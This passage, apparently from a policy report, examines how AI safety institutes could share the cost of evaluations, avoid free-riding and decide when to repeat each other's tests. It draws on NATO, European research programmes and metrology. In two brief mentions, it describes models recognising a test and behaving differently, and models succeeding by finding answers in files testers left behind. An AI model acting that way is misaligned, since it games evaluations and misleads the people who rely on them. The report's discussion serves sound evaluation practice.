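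The Alignment Project's rule on who pays for what is loose. Everyone applies through the same British government website, and a panel assesses the full applications against common criteria. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Funders may also set additional terms for companies that apply. The recommended project length also depends on who pays. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funds directly and 6 to 24 months for projects in general.

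This arrangement most resembles a virtual common pot, because there is one competition but the funders keep some control over their own money. Unlike in a virtual common pot, the funders can sort proposals by what they want to support, and no published rule limits them to funding researchers in their own countries. There is also no published ranking that binds all the funders.

OpenAI's contribution seems to have worked more like money in a real pot. The company said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not influence selection and would allow the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already approved. Outsiders can't check how the other funders behaved without knowing who paid for which project.

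### What would a joint call by several institutes have to settle?

The institutes would first have to decide whether applicants' nationality matters. The Alignment Project's 60 grants went to eight countries, at least five of which have no government among the funders, because the public funders come from only three. The British institute's announcement describes three of the projects. One is at Stanford and another involves economists at Yale and MIT, but the US institute isn't a funder. Under a strict virtual pot, nobody could have paid for the American researchers.

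A real common pot would solve this, but a minister would have to defend sending public money to wealthy American universities. A reserve looks like the more realistic compromise, though the institutes would have to find the money for it because the Network has no equivalent of the EU budget. Private money could fund the reserve, since a foundation doesn't need to spend its grants in its own country. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about 21% of the Alignment Project's funding, close to the EU's share of Eurostars. But the institutes test OpenAI's models, so money from a foundation would be less awkward.

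The institutes could also reduce the problems juste retour causes by letting teams from a single country apply. When a proposal needs researchers from three countries, it is blocked if any of the three governments runs out of money. If each proposal comes from one country, a government that runs out blocks only its own researchers. Researchers would cooperate less across borders, but the institutes would still get a common ranking and could use the reserve for the best proposals that missed out.

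Funders also have to agree on whether the ranking binds them. The British institute concentrates on security, so it might not want to pay for a highly ranked study of bias in hiring software. Letting each funder rescore the proposals avoids that dispute, but an excellent proposal can then fail because its subject is nobody's priority. Europe had this problem when countries approved a common agenda and then funded only the parts they liked.

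The funders would also need rules on conflicts of interest. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. According to the institute's announcement, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and it doesn't mention any role for the advisers. Overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a small field, so a joint call should state who must withdraw from which decisions.

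Finally, the institutes would have to agree on contracts and payment dates, because a delay in paying one partner can hold up a whole project. In Eurostars' second phase, countries took an average of 9.7 months from the application deadline to a signed contract in the first round, and 6.6 months in the fourteenth. One ERA-NET Cofund network, which received 570 outline proposals, took 18 months from opening its call to starting the projects. The Alignment Project planned to make its decisions within four months of its launch but announced its grants after nearly seven. One institute ran a single application process for it, which probably made it faster than a call in which every country applies its own rules.

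## When does one country free-ride on another's work?

A virtual common pot keeps a country's grant money with its own researchers, but it can't stop other countries from using what those researchers publish. If the British institute publishes a good test of hacking ability, the Japanese institute can use it without paying for its development. This does no harm if the British would have written the test anyway, but useful work goes undone when governments don't fund it because they expect someone else to.

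### Why the most interested country pays the most

NATO's members were arguing about free-riding in the 1960s. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed that such a pattern could arise even if every ally was acting in its own interest.

An army that deters an attack protects all the allies, but the ally that adds a soldier pays the whole cost. Each paying ally therefore stops when one more unit of defence is worth only as much to itself as it costs. If V₁ is the value of that unit to the first ally, V₂ its value to the second, and C its cost, the alliance as a whole would do best to continue until

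V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ = C

But each ally stops buying defence when its own V equals C. The allies therefore buy too little in total, and the one that values defence most pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit. In the simplest version of the model, the larger country buys as much as it wants for itself. That is more than the smaller country would have bought alone, so the smaller country buys nothing.

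Across 14 NATO members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, though the correlation was moderate (0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any other member except the United States. It was trying to suppress an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that forces raised for a national goal like this could still add to NATO's strength. They thought some differences of purpose could help an alliance, because allies with motives of their own contribute more.

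Institutes can benefit from each other's work even when each acts in its own country's interest. Britain develops hacking tests because its government cares about security, and CAISI works on shared methods partly to promote American interests, but other members benefit from both. However, work that depends on one government's motives can stop when those motives change.

### An illustration: who builds the test suite?

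Suppose three institutes, A, B and C, could all use a suite of tests that costs 10 to build. The suite is worth 12 to A, 6 to B and 4 to C. Then A's government changes A's mandate, and the suite is worth only 8 to A.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the suite at first | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Gain if A builds it alone | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Worth after A's mandate changes | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
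| Gain if A still builds it alone | −2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Gain if A pays 5, B pays 3 and C pays 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

At first, A builds the suite alone because it still gains 2. B and C pay nothing, but neither would have built the suite alone, and their use of it costs A nothing. After the change of mandate, none of them will build it alone, although together they value it at 18. All three would gain by sharing the cost.

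They may still fail to agree. A and B could cover the cost without C, and A and C could do it without B, so B and C can each hope that the other will pay. A can't bluff as easily, because B and C would do no better than break even by building the suite without it. Olson and Zeckhauser likewise expected smaller allies to have the bargaining advantage, since a large ally loses more by withholding its contribution.

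Free-riding was harmless at the start only because the suite was all or nothing. Suppose A could add a module for more languages that costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 1 each to B and C. A won't add it, even though the three together value it at 4. So a shared resource can be smaller than its users would like even when one country willingly pays for it.

### Does the best, the total or the weakest effort count?

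Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that the allies' forces add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this case with two others, one in which only the largest contribution counts and one in which only the smallest does. Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, *Why Cooperate?*, uses a similar division. In a review of the book with the same title, Anomaly (2009) gives the examples of deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country could do; slowing climate change, which takes the combined efforts of many; and eradicating polio, which fails if any country drops out.

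The quality of a published test method, like that of the asteroid defence, depends on the best single effort. Once the British institute released Inspect, its testing tool, the others could use it in joint tests, and a slightly worse tool from another member would have added little. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* likewise lists knowledge among the goods that depend on the best single effort.

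Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall furthest short in these best-effort cases. One country can do the whole job, but if no country gains enough to justify doing it, as happens after A's mandate changes, small contributions are useless and everyone waits for someone else.

Coverage of languages and risks is closer to the case where efforts add up. If one institute stays out, the other results are still useful and another member could fill the gap. Free-riding is probably less of a problem with languages than with risks. Kenya has its own reasons to want tests in Kiswahili, whereas every member can use a good English-language test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, so each may leave the work of developing one to the others. The languages most likely to go untested are those that matter to no institute's government.

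Keeping shared secrets depends on the weakest member. If ten institutes hold the same confidential test questions, one careless institute can leak them all, however careful the other nine are. Hirshleifer found that members under-contribute less in such weakest-link cases, since a member that cuts corners can't rely on the others to make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) also found, in laboratory experiments, the least free-riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-effort case.

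But if the weakest institute can't afford better security, urging it to do its share won't help. A richer member that has already secured its own systems might do better to pay for security at the weaker one. Otherwise, the members would have to share the secret with fewer institutes.

### What could an institute keep for contributors?

An institute can't keep a published method from countries that didn't contribute, but it can withhold private test questions, detailed logs, or findings about an unreleased model. When the British institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026 and other governments wanted to learn from the work, Britain could in principle have asked for something in return.

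Sharing results with one more country costs very little, so the only financial reason to withhold them is to persuade that country to pay. An institute may also lack the right to trade what it knows, if a developer let it test a model on condition that it keep the details confidential.

### Who paid for Europe's clinical trials partnership?

In 2003, European governments set up the European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership (EDCTP) to test treatments and vaccines for HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis in sub-Saharan Africa. The EU provided €200 million, and the participating countries were supposed to match it. The target applied to them as a group, and no country had a fixed share.

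Van Velzen, Kamal and colleagues (2009), in *Independent External Evaluation Report*, set out who had contributed by April 2008:

| Countries | Share of national contributions |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nearly 42% |
| France, Sweden, Netherlands, Belgium, Spain, Norway | 7% to 9% each |
| Denmark, Germany, Ireland | Less than 10% together |
| Switzerland, Italy, Austria, Greece, Portugal, Luxembourg | Almost nothing |

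A country's interest in the subject explains this pattern better than the size of its economy, which doesn't account for Germany and Italy being near the bottom. Britain, France and Belgium had national research programmes on these diseases, while Germany had only separate projects. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, in which the "larger" member is the one that values the shared good most.

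Van Velzen and colleagues calculated that the countries would have matched the EU's money if they had all contributed as the six in the middle group did. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes Luxembourg would pay as much as France. The evaluators said contributions should take each country's size into account.

### When existing projects count as contributions

Countries could contribute in kind by declaring research they funded themselves. The head of the responsible Commission finance unit told the evaluators that the countries managed these projects themselves, without coordinating them through EDCTP. On average, only 17% of the countries' spending on the three diseases in Africa went through EDCTP, although the share rose from zero in 2003 to 38% in 2008.

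The total also depended on which spending the partnership counted. In July 2009 it put the countries' contributions at less than €100 million. In November its director estimated nearly €175 million, but this included €75 million that two or more countries had spent jointly on related work.

A second programme began in 2014 with clearer rules for national projects. Pandya and Weinberg write in *The PSIA instrument and its value for the EDCTP programme* that a project counted as a national contribution once it appeared in the partnership's annual work plan. The partnership accepted 400 such projects for 2014 to 2020. European countries supplied 280, worth €995 million, and African countries, which could now be members, supplied 120, worth €67 million.

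By the end of 2023 the participating countries had declared €1.2 billion in contributions, far more than the €683 million they needed to match the EU. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) counts this as a success, but notes that the rules set no minimum cash contribution, so a "symbolic Euro" would have been enough.

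The evaluation gives three totals for the cash countries paid: €13.4 million, €169 million and €179 million. The lowest is hard to believe, because EDCTP had already reported €30.3 million by the end of 2018. Eight of the 14 European members had paid something by then, and Britain had paid 70% of the total. Even if the highest figure is correct, cash made up only about 15% of what the countries declared.

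Contributions in kind can be as useful as cash. Pandya and Weinberg found that the national projects closely matched the partnership's priorities and sometimes filled gaps in its own research. But a country might have funded a matching project anyway, so it could declare its existing work, add nothing, and help the group beat its target. The €1.2 billion is a measure of the relevant research the countries were funding, and it can't be used to work out how much they funded because of the partnership.

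The current programme, Global Health EDCTP3, has the same difficulty. By the end of 2025, its members had planned €767.8 million of national activities and spent €346.7 million of that, while they put €14.6 million in cash into the 2025 calls. Global Health EDCTP3's *What €768 million is building* (2026) argues that cash alone can't get governments to direct their hospitals, regulators and research agencies toward the same goals. That is a good argument for aligning programmes, but the activities also include more than €3 million from Denmark to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. Denmark might well have given Gavi the money without the partnership.

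### Was it a problem that countries could join joint calls cheaply?

European countries could also take part in joint calls while paying little or, like Greece in Eurostars, nothing towards grants. This probably did the other members little financial harm, because members of a virtual common pot don't pay for each other's researchers. Shared running costs were more of a problem, because some members of the Joint Programming Initiatives didn't help to pay them. The AI institutes would face the same problem if they set up a joint secretariat, even if each funded only its own tests.

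### Would matched funding help?

One remedy is for an outside funder to add to what members pay. In the illustration, any subsidy above 2 would again make A willing to build the suite. The EU's matching money did much the same for the clinical trials partnership, but the target for national contributions covered the whole group, so some countries could leave Britain and a few others to meet it. The Commission extended the end of its grant from 2008 to 2010, and the evaluators supported a further extension to 2013, partly because national contributions were late.

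Without an outside funder, the Network's members could agree to each pay a fixed percentage of every shared project. If C's share is 20%, C pays 2 for a suite that costs 10, and A no longer has to weigh its own benefit against the full cost.

NATO members each paid a fixed percentage of the cost of shared pipelines and supply depots. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of these shared costs. The fixed percentages may not be the only reason the other members paid so much. The facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, which gave those countries another reason to pay.

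The institutes would still have to agree on the percentages and could get stuck in the same bargaining as before. An institute whose mandate doesn't cover hacking has a good case for paying nothing towards a hacking test. Separate percentages for each subject would be fairer but would take longer to negotiate.

### Should there be a minimum contribution?

Van Velzen and colleagues wanted firm commitments from each country before a second programme began. They also proposed giving a vote only to countries that had committed cash or in-kind contributions. Rules like these would stop a member from relying entirely on the others to meet a shared target.

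However, a flat fee could do more harm than good. If each country in the illustration had to pay 5, C would leave, because the suite is worth only 4 to it. A and B would then pay the full cost between them and gain nothing from C's absence. The Network could lose a poorer member such as Kenya this way, along with its testing in Kiswahili.

Fees that vary between members are easier to justify, but members still have to pay them. The United Nations uses a formula to set each member's share. Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger economies were better at paying their shares in 1961, even though countries that fell short risked losing prestige and membership rights.

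### Can members contribute work instead of money?

Members that can't pay much cash can most obviously contribute work in kind. Under Global Health EDCTP3, Uganda is spending more than €10 million on vaccine trials, nearly as much as Britain is spending on the roll-out of malaria vaccines. In the Network, Kenya has already contributed fraud tasks and translations to a joint test.

Countries can relabel work they were already doing as a contribution. The institutes could reduce this problem by counting only work that members requested in advance and that others could use. The Kenyan tasks would qualify, but a study the British institute had already planned for its own ministers would not. This rule would also exclude some useful work, and members would have to agree on what a translated test is worth compared with a month of computing time.

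Some work also requires cash. In 2024 the clinical trials partnership launched a €12 million emergency call for research on mpox, with €7.1 million from member countries. Existing national projects would have been hard to redirect that quickly. The institutes would also need some cash to pay a secretariat or rent computing power for an urgent test.

### Should non-contributors lose access?

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out. Barrett credits the sanctions with preventing free-riding, and contrasts the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose emissions limits did not apply to more than 150 countries. Anomaly thinks the comparison is incomplete, because substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals were relatively cheap, while cutting greenhouse gases cost much more. A threat of exclusion therefore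 works best when countries can afford to join.

The institutes could reserve private test questions and detailed logs for contributors. In the illustration, B should be willing to pay up to 6 for access and C up to 4. But if C has no money to spare, excluding it means losing a benefit worth 4 without lowering anyone's costs.

Excluding a member can also hurt those who stay. An institute without the logs can't check the others' results, and its government may miss a danger that then crosses borders, so the threat to exclude it might not be believable. Olson and Zeckhauser made a similar point about NATO, whose larger members could hardly threaten to leave a small ally undefended when its defeat would strengthen their enemy.

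Giving contributors more influence might work better. Everyone could read the published methods, but only members that contributed money or agreed work would decide what to test next. Olson and Zeckhauser thought some allies would pay more in return for influence, but those that lost influence would value the alliance less and pay less. The institutes would therefore have to set the contribution required for a vote low enough that a member like Kenya could meet it with translations and test tasks.

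## When is a repeated evaluation wasteful, and when is it a useful check?

Institutes that share work have to decide which tests to run twice. A second institute may learn nothing from repeating a test, or it may catch a danger the first one missed. Which is more likely depends mainly on how different the two tests are.

European governments have complained about duplicated research for more than two decades, but their experience provides little evidence of its cost.

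### Has anyone measured duplication in European research?

In 2000 the EU's research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, said Europe's research effort was "no more than the simple addition" of what the EU and its 15 members each did. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation, Busquin partly blamed this for Europe's weak position compared with the United States. Hünermund and Licht later wrote that national funding leads to duplication and that 87% of public spending on research and development in 2014 was still national.

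That percentage measures who pays for research, so it can't show how much work is repeated. If France funds research on diagnosing dementia and Sweden funds research on caring for patients, all the money is national, but neither country is duplicating the other's work. Two teams with EU grants could be running nearly the same experiment. To measure duplication, someone would have to compare the projects and judge whether anyone learned anything from the second one.

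No study appears to have done this across Europe. The closest attempts measure how well researchers are connected. *Is Europe Evolving Toward an Integrated Research Area?* (2013) used patents and publications to map who worked together, whose patents cited whose, and how inventors moved. It compared EU countries with others and found little integration beyond the worldwide trend. The European Commission's *Divided we fall behind* (2025) used similar data for 2000 to 2023 and found that European research hubs were much more weakly linked to each other than American hubs were.

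Both are good evidence that Europe's research is fragmented, but weak evidence that it is repetitive, because laboratories with no links may be studying different things and laboratories that know each other well may be competing to reach the same result.

In *European Research Area*, a 2016 study for the European Parliament, Salm and Zandstra cautiously estimate that shortcomings in carrying out the EU's research-area policy cost €3 billion a year. The policy also covers researchers' freedom to work abroad, gender equality and access to scientific knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of duplication alone. Even the full €3 billion is less than 4% of the €80 billion that the EU and its members spent on public research in 2005.

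### Why some repetition is worth paying for

The European Commission asked a panel of experts to make a convincing case for a more integrated research area. In *High Level Panel on the Socio-Economic Benefits of the European Research Area*, Mitsos, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2012) listed less duplication among the benefits. But they also warned that eliminating duplication completely would harm science, a notable concession given their task.

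They reasoned that because nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed, funders do better to back several, especially in young fields with many scattered discoveries to make. Beyond some point, though, another project adds less than it costs. Mitsos and colleagues compared this to a patent race, in which competitors together spend more than they would if they could agree on a joint strategy.

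They gave no measurements, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reliable new test would be worth 10 units, each attempt to develop one costs 1 unit, and each approach has a 40% chance of working, whether or not the others do.

| Different approaches tried | Chance that at least one works | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 78% | 4.8 |
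| 4 | 87% | 4.7 |

Three approaches are best here, and a fourth is slightly wasteful. But if three institutes try the same approach and would all fail for the same reason, the chance of success stays at 40% and the expected gain falls to 1.

This argument is strongest for unsolved problems. For example, a model may recognise a test and behave differently without mentioning the test in its output. NAAIMES describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research, so several institutes could usefully try different methods at once. The argument doesn't justify three institutes running the same established benchmark.

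Mitsos and colleagues hoped that Joint Programming Initiatives would reduce duplication to "the appropriate level", but didn't explain how a government would recognise that level.

### How much does a second test add?

Repeating a finished test differs from trying several approaches because the first institute already has an answer and the second wants to check it. The following figures are also invented.

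Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time when a model has it. If a second test misses it equally often and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, both will miss the capability in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases.

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that both tests share, such as a kind of attack that neither includes. Both tests always fail in those 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each test misses a further 10 points, which is one case in eight. The chance that both miss is therefore

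0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)² = 0.2125, or about 21%.

| Part of the 30% that comes from a shared blind spot | Both tests miss | Extra cases the second test catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 21% |
| 10 points | 14% | 16% |
| 20 points | 21% | 9% |
| All 30 points | 30% | None |

A weaker second test can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If it misses half of all cases but its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, the two together miss only 15%. Adding a test as good as the first but with the 20-point blind spot would leave more cases missed.

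The difference also affects how much a government should trust two reassuring reports. Suppose experts initially give a model a 20% chance of having the capability, and the tests never raise false alarms. One negative result lowers the chance to about 7%. A second negative result lowers it to about 2% if the tests are unrelated, but only to about 5% if they share the 20-point blind spot.

Tests raise false alarms, and more testing produces more of them. If two tests each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and their errors are unrelated, together they will flag 19%. When institutes get different results, they have to find out why, because always accepting the more worrying result would hold back many harmless models.

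### Where do shared blind spots come from?

Two institutes can miss the same problem if they use the same public questions, use the same language model to grade the answers, or access the tested model through the same company. NAAIMES warns that a provider can run a model in a degraded state, for instance because it has stored the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. That would lower the model's scores at both institutes. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating any large gap.

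The choice of staff also affects how useful a repeated evaluation is, because specialists who trained together may expect the same kinds of attack and write similar prompts. A second team is more useful if it designs its tests before seeing the first team's, although explaining any difference in the results then takes longer.

The Network's guidance recommends standard testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, because it reduces coding errors and makes results easier to reproduce. But a flaw in shared software would affect every institute, as the faulty puzzles did in July 2025. The institutes could keep common formats for recording results while varying the tasks and graders.

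An exact repeat can still show whether the first institute failed to report a setting that others need, or whether a score was partly luck. It is less useful for finding faults in the test itself. For example, rerunning Singapore's faulty set-up from the 2024 pilot would probably have produced the same low score.

A test of a changed model is not really a repeat. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluation should be continuous and follow a system's behaviour over time and across different inputs. If a developer updates a model after the British institute has tested it, a Japanese test of the new version may be worthwhile even if it uses the same questions.

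### What does a repeat cost?

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, discuss how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. Several of them work at the EU AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They separate the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it, which includes computing and people's time. They also count intrusiveness, such as when a test requires access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupts a service.

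An exact repeat avoids most of the development costs. The most informative kind of repeat is often the most expensive because it uses different methods, which have to be developed. Institutes can vary a second test more cheaply, for example by writing some new questions or changing the grader.

Specialists are probably harder to spare than computing time. If an institute's only hacking team spends a month repeating a British test, it can't spend that month on a risk that nobody has examined. Even if the computing is free, the repeat should be more useful than the work it displaces.

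Repeated evaluations also take up developers' time. If three government institutes each needed ten business days with a model before release, as METR had with Mythos 5.1, testing one after another would take six weeks. They could test at the same time, but the company might then have to set up access and answer questions for three teams at once. Nobody seems to have published figures on the burden that overlapping government requests place on developers, so it's hard to know how serious it is.

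EU law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues explain that a test must therefore reach a minimum level of usefulness, there must be no equally informative test that is less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They were considering what one regulator may require of a company, but the second condition is also helpful when several governments want to evaluate the same model. Reading a partner's logs is much less burdensome for the developer than a new test, so a second institute should ask for access to the model only if it could learn something that isn't in the logs.

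### The French advice on priorities

The French institute, INESIA, published advice in 2026 for evaluators with limited time, computing, access and expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first establish which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what results would change the next step. They should then start with light testing to see whether more is justified, and state the limitations in their report.

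This would rule out many repeated tests. If a ministry has already decided to keep a model out of its networks, no score on another hacking test will change that decision, so the institute can leave the test to others.

If institutes repeat an evaluation only when the result could change a decision, they should count the choice of future tests as a decision. Otherwise, they could rule out too many repeats. A repeat may not change what a government does about today's model, but it could expose a faulty method that several institutes plan to use for years.

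The French advice doesn't settle how much low-compute testing is enough. NAAIMES still lists as an open question whether lower-compute versions of evaluations count as good practice.

### Accept, spot-check or repeat?

An institute can choose among three responses to a partner's result, based on how serious a mistake would be and how much of the partner's work it can see.

| Response | When to choose it | What the second institute does |
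|---|---|---|
| Accept | The method is established and the logs are available, or no likely result would change a decision | Reads the report and notes its limits |
| Spot-check | The result matters, and the method is new, the set-up is uncertain or the score is surprising | Reads a random sample of logs, regrades some answers and runs a few tasks |
| Fully repeat | A missed danger could do serious harm, and either the spot-check finds a problem or important doubts remain | Tests again with different methods and staff |

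An institute should usually check a reassuring result more carefully than an alarming one. If a model breaks into a test computer, a specialist can read the logs to see how. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. Some successes need checking too, since models can find answers online or in files the testers left behind by mistake.

A small spot-check can find common faults. In the July 2025 hacking tests, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of problems with the test environment. A partner who read ten randomly chosen failed attempts from each model would have had about a 75% chance of seeing at least one with such signs for the first model, and over 99% for the second. Reading ten attempts would be much less likely to reveal a rare fault, and reading more would not show how a model handles a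 task that the test left out.

An institute can also spot-check a partner's result by running an easier test. Mougan and colleagues compare three methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, directs the model to code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up, while CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. If a partner reports that a model can't exploit such flaws, and the model clearly fails even with HonestCyberEval's hints, the institute can be more confident in the report. If the model succeeds with the hints, the partner may still be right, but it is worth running one of the harder tests.

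The institute can roughly estimate what it would gain from a full repeat. In the earlier example, a model that had passed one test still had a 7% chance of being dangerous. An unrelated second test would have about a 5% chance of finding the danger, so if the test cost €1 million, a finding would have to prevent at least €20 million of harm to justify the cost. With the 20-point blind spot, the chance falls to about 2%, and the harm prevented would have to be about €50 million. A test for help with biological weapons could easily prevent more harm than either amount, but a test for clumsy translations probably wouldn't.

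If the partner can't share its logs, the second institute can do only a limited spot-check. It then has to accept the result with more doubt or ask the developer for its own access. When there isn't time for a full repeat before release, the second institute can run the few tasks most likely to expose a serious mistake and finish the rest afterward.

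## Can one institute rely on another's results?

National bodies in two other fields have found ways to avoid some of the work of checking each other's results one by one. Measurement institutes accept each other's certificates because each has shown publicly how accurate its measurements are. European agencies that assess new medicines now share one report on the clinical evidence, and each country still decides what the medicine is worth. AI safety institutes could fairly soon do the same, sharing evidence while making their own decisions. Accepting each other's results as measurement institutes do will take longer, because there is no agreed way to state how accurate an AI evaluation is.

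### The 1999 arrangement on measurements

Most countries have a national metrology institute, which keeps the official standards for quantities such as mass, length and time. It calibrates other laboratories' instruments and issues certificates. If foreign customers didn't trust those certificates, an exporter might need to get the same instrument recalibrated in every country.

In October 1999, institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement to prevent this. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states of the Metre Convention, the main treaty on measurement, and from 39 associate members, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*. NIST, which houses CAISI, signed for the United States, according to its *Information about the International Comparisons Database*, so it already takes part in such a system.

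The arrangement has four parts:

1. Each institute declares what it can measure, over what range and how accurately.
2. It joins comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same object and report their results.
3. Other institutes review its declared capabilities and its quality management.
4. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes the comparisons and the approved capabilities in a free public register.

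According to BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015), mutual recognition depends on both the comparisons and the reviews. A comparison shows that an institute measured well once, when it knew that others would see the result. The review gives some reason to expect that it measures equally well in routine work. Institutes from other regions review each region's declarations, as BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2018) describes, which makes it harder for neighbours to approve each other's claims as a favour.

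In a typical comparison, a metal weight travels from one institute to the next. Each reports a value x and an uncertainty U(x), the margin within which it is confident the true value lies. The organisers also work out a reference value. An institute's degree of equivalence is its distance from that value, together with the uncertainty of the distance. If the reference value doesn't depend on the institute's own result, the formulas are

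d = x − x_ref

U(d) = √(U(x)² + U(x_ref)²)

The result is consistent with the reference value if d, ignoring its sign, is no larger than U(d). In this invented example, the reference value is 20 micrograms above 100 grams, with an uncertainty of 6 micrograms.

| Institute | Result (micrograms above 100 g) | d | U(d) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 ± 8 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 50 ± 8 | 30 | 10 | No |
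| C | 50 ± 40 | 30 | about 40 | Yes |

B and C reported the same weight, but only B has a problem, because it claimed to be more accurate than it was. It has to find its error or declare a larger uncertainty. C has worse equipment than A, but a customer who needs only a rough value can safely use its certificate. An institute can therefore join without being as accurate as the best ones, as long as it knows how accurate its own measurements are.

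Recognition also applies to one declared capability at a time. By 2016 the register held more than 24,000 declared capabilities and almost 1,400 comparisons, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016). AI safety institutes could follow the same principle, so that a partner might accept Britain's hacking tests without having to accept its biology tests.

### Did joint research lead metrology institutes to specialise?

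European metrology institutes later funded research together. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes a "European metrology dilemma", in which customers wanted more kinds of measurement and greater precision while public funding stayed flat. The institutes responded with a series of joint programmes, most run by their association, EURAMET.

| Programme | National money | EU money |
|---|---|---|
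| iMERA-Plus, a single call | At least two-thirds of €63 million or more | Up to 33% |
| European Metrology Research Programme (EMRP) | €219 million, against a target of €200 million | Matching contribution |
| European Metrology Programme for Innovation and Research (EMPIR), calls from 2014 to 2020 | €300 million | €300 million |
| European Partnership on Metrology, from 2021 | €389 million committed | €300 million |

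The iMERA-Plus call had a sensible way to avoid the funding gaps that troubled Eurostars. Countries first narrowed the research topics to those that could attract national money, according to CORDIS. Independent referees from across Europe then chose among the proposals. This made it less likely that a highly ranked project would include a partner whose country couldn't pay.

Twenty-three countries took part in EMRP and together exceeded their funding target by about 10%, according to EURAMET. EMPIR formally closed in May 2026 after 240 projects, which produced about 2,000 peer-reviewed papers, according to the French metrology network (RNMF, 2026).

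The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that EMPIR had coordinated or influenced 52% of national spending on metrology research, just above its 50% target. This share had been stable for a decade. Institutes in Albania, Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta did not take part, and the external evaluators blamed a lack of staff and money. The members paid EMPIR's running costs themselves, about €25 million by the end of 2023.

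There is much less evidence that the institutes specialised. The 52% figure measures how much research money the programme influenced, and a country could count towards it without giving up a laboratory. One of the evaluation's own examples suggests that institutes kept their own services. An EMPIR project developed a way to send very precise time signals through optical fibre, as a backup for satellites. The project saved institutes in Finland, Italy and Britain from developing the technique separately, but each now offers its own time service based on it.

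That outcome may be reasonable for something as important as a time signal. But the AI institutes shouldn't expect joint research on its own to persuade governments to close national testing teams. They also don't need a research fund before they can recognise each other's work, since the 1999 arrangement includes many countries outside the European programmes.

### How often did countries use joint reports on medicines?

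Before a new medicine goes on sale in the EU, regulators check that it is safe and works. Each country then decides whether its health system should pay for it, and at what price. To inform this decision, national agencies carry out a health technology assessment (HTA), which compares the medicine with existing treatments. Much of the clinical evidence is the same everywhere, so agencies in different countries used to review the same trials.

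In 2006 they set up the European Network for Health Technology Assessment (EUnetHTA) to share some of this work. *EUnetHTA relative effectiveness assessments*, by Willemsen, Ettinger and colleagues, describes the network's last phase, from 2016 to 2021, when it produced 43 joint reports. Sixteen were on medicines and the rest on other technologies, such as medical devices.

The reports covered the disease and its current treatment, and the new product's technical features, safety and effectiveness. They left out costs, ethics, law and the organisation of care, because these depend on the country.

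Even the clinical part was hard to share. An assessment needs a precise question, which agencies call a PICO after its four parts: the population of patients, the intervention (the new treatment), the comparator (the treatment it might replace) and the outcomes. If Spanish and Swedish doctors normally prescribe different drugs for a disease, a trial comparing the new treatment with the drug used in Spain may not help Sweden.

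EUnetHTA asked agencies whether they agreed with the proposed questions for 13 assessments of medicines, and about 15 agencies replied each time. On average, 88% agreed with the intervention and 75% with the population, but only 59% agreed with the comparator and 54% with the outcomes, which together define what counts as an improvement.

Counts of how often countries used the reports vary a lot. EUnetHTA counted 46 uses of the first five reports, but 18 of these only spread the word about them. Health economists at the University of Sheffield pointed out in *EUnetHTA Implementation* (ScHARR HEDS, 2018) that each of the 28 EU countries could have used each of the five reports, making 140 possible uses, so the remaining 28 uses came to 20%. Even in those cases, agencies seem to have treated the joint report as one more source and otherwise worked as before.

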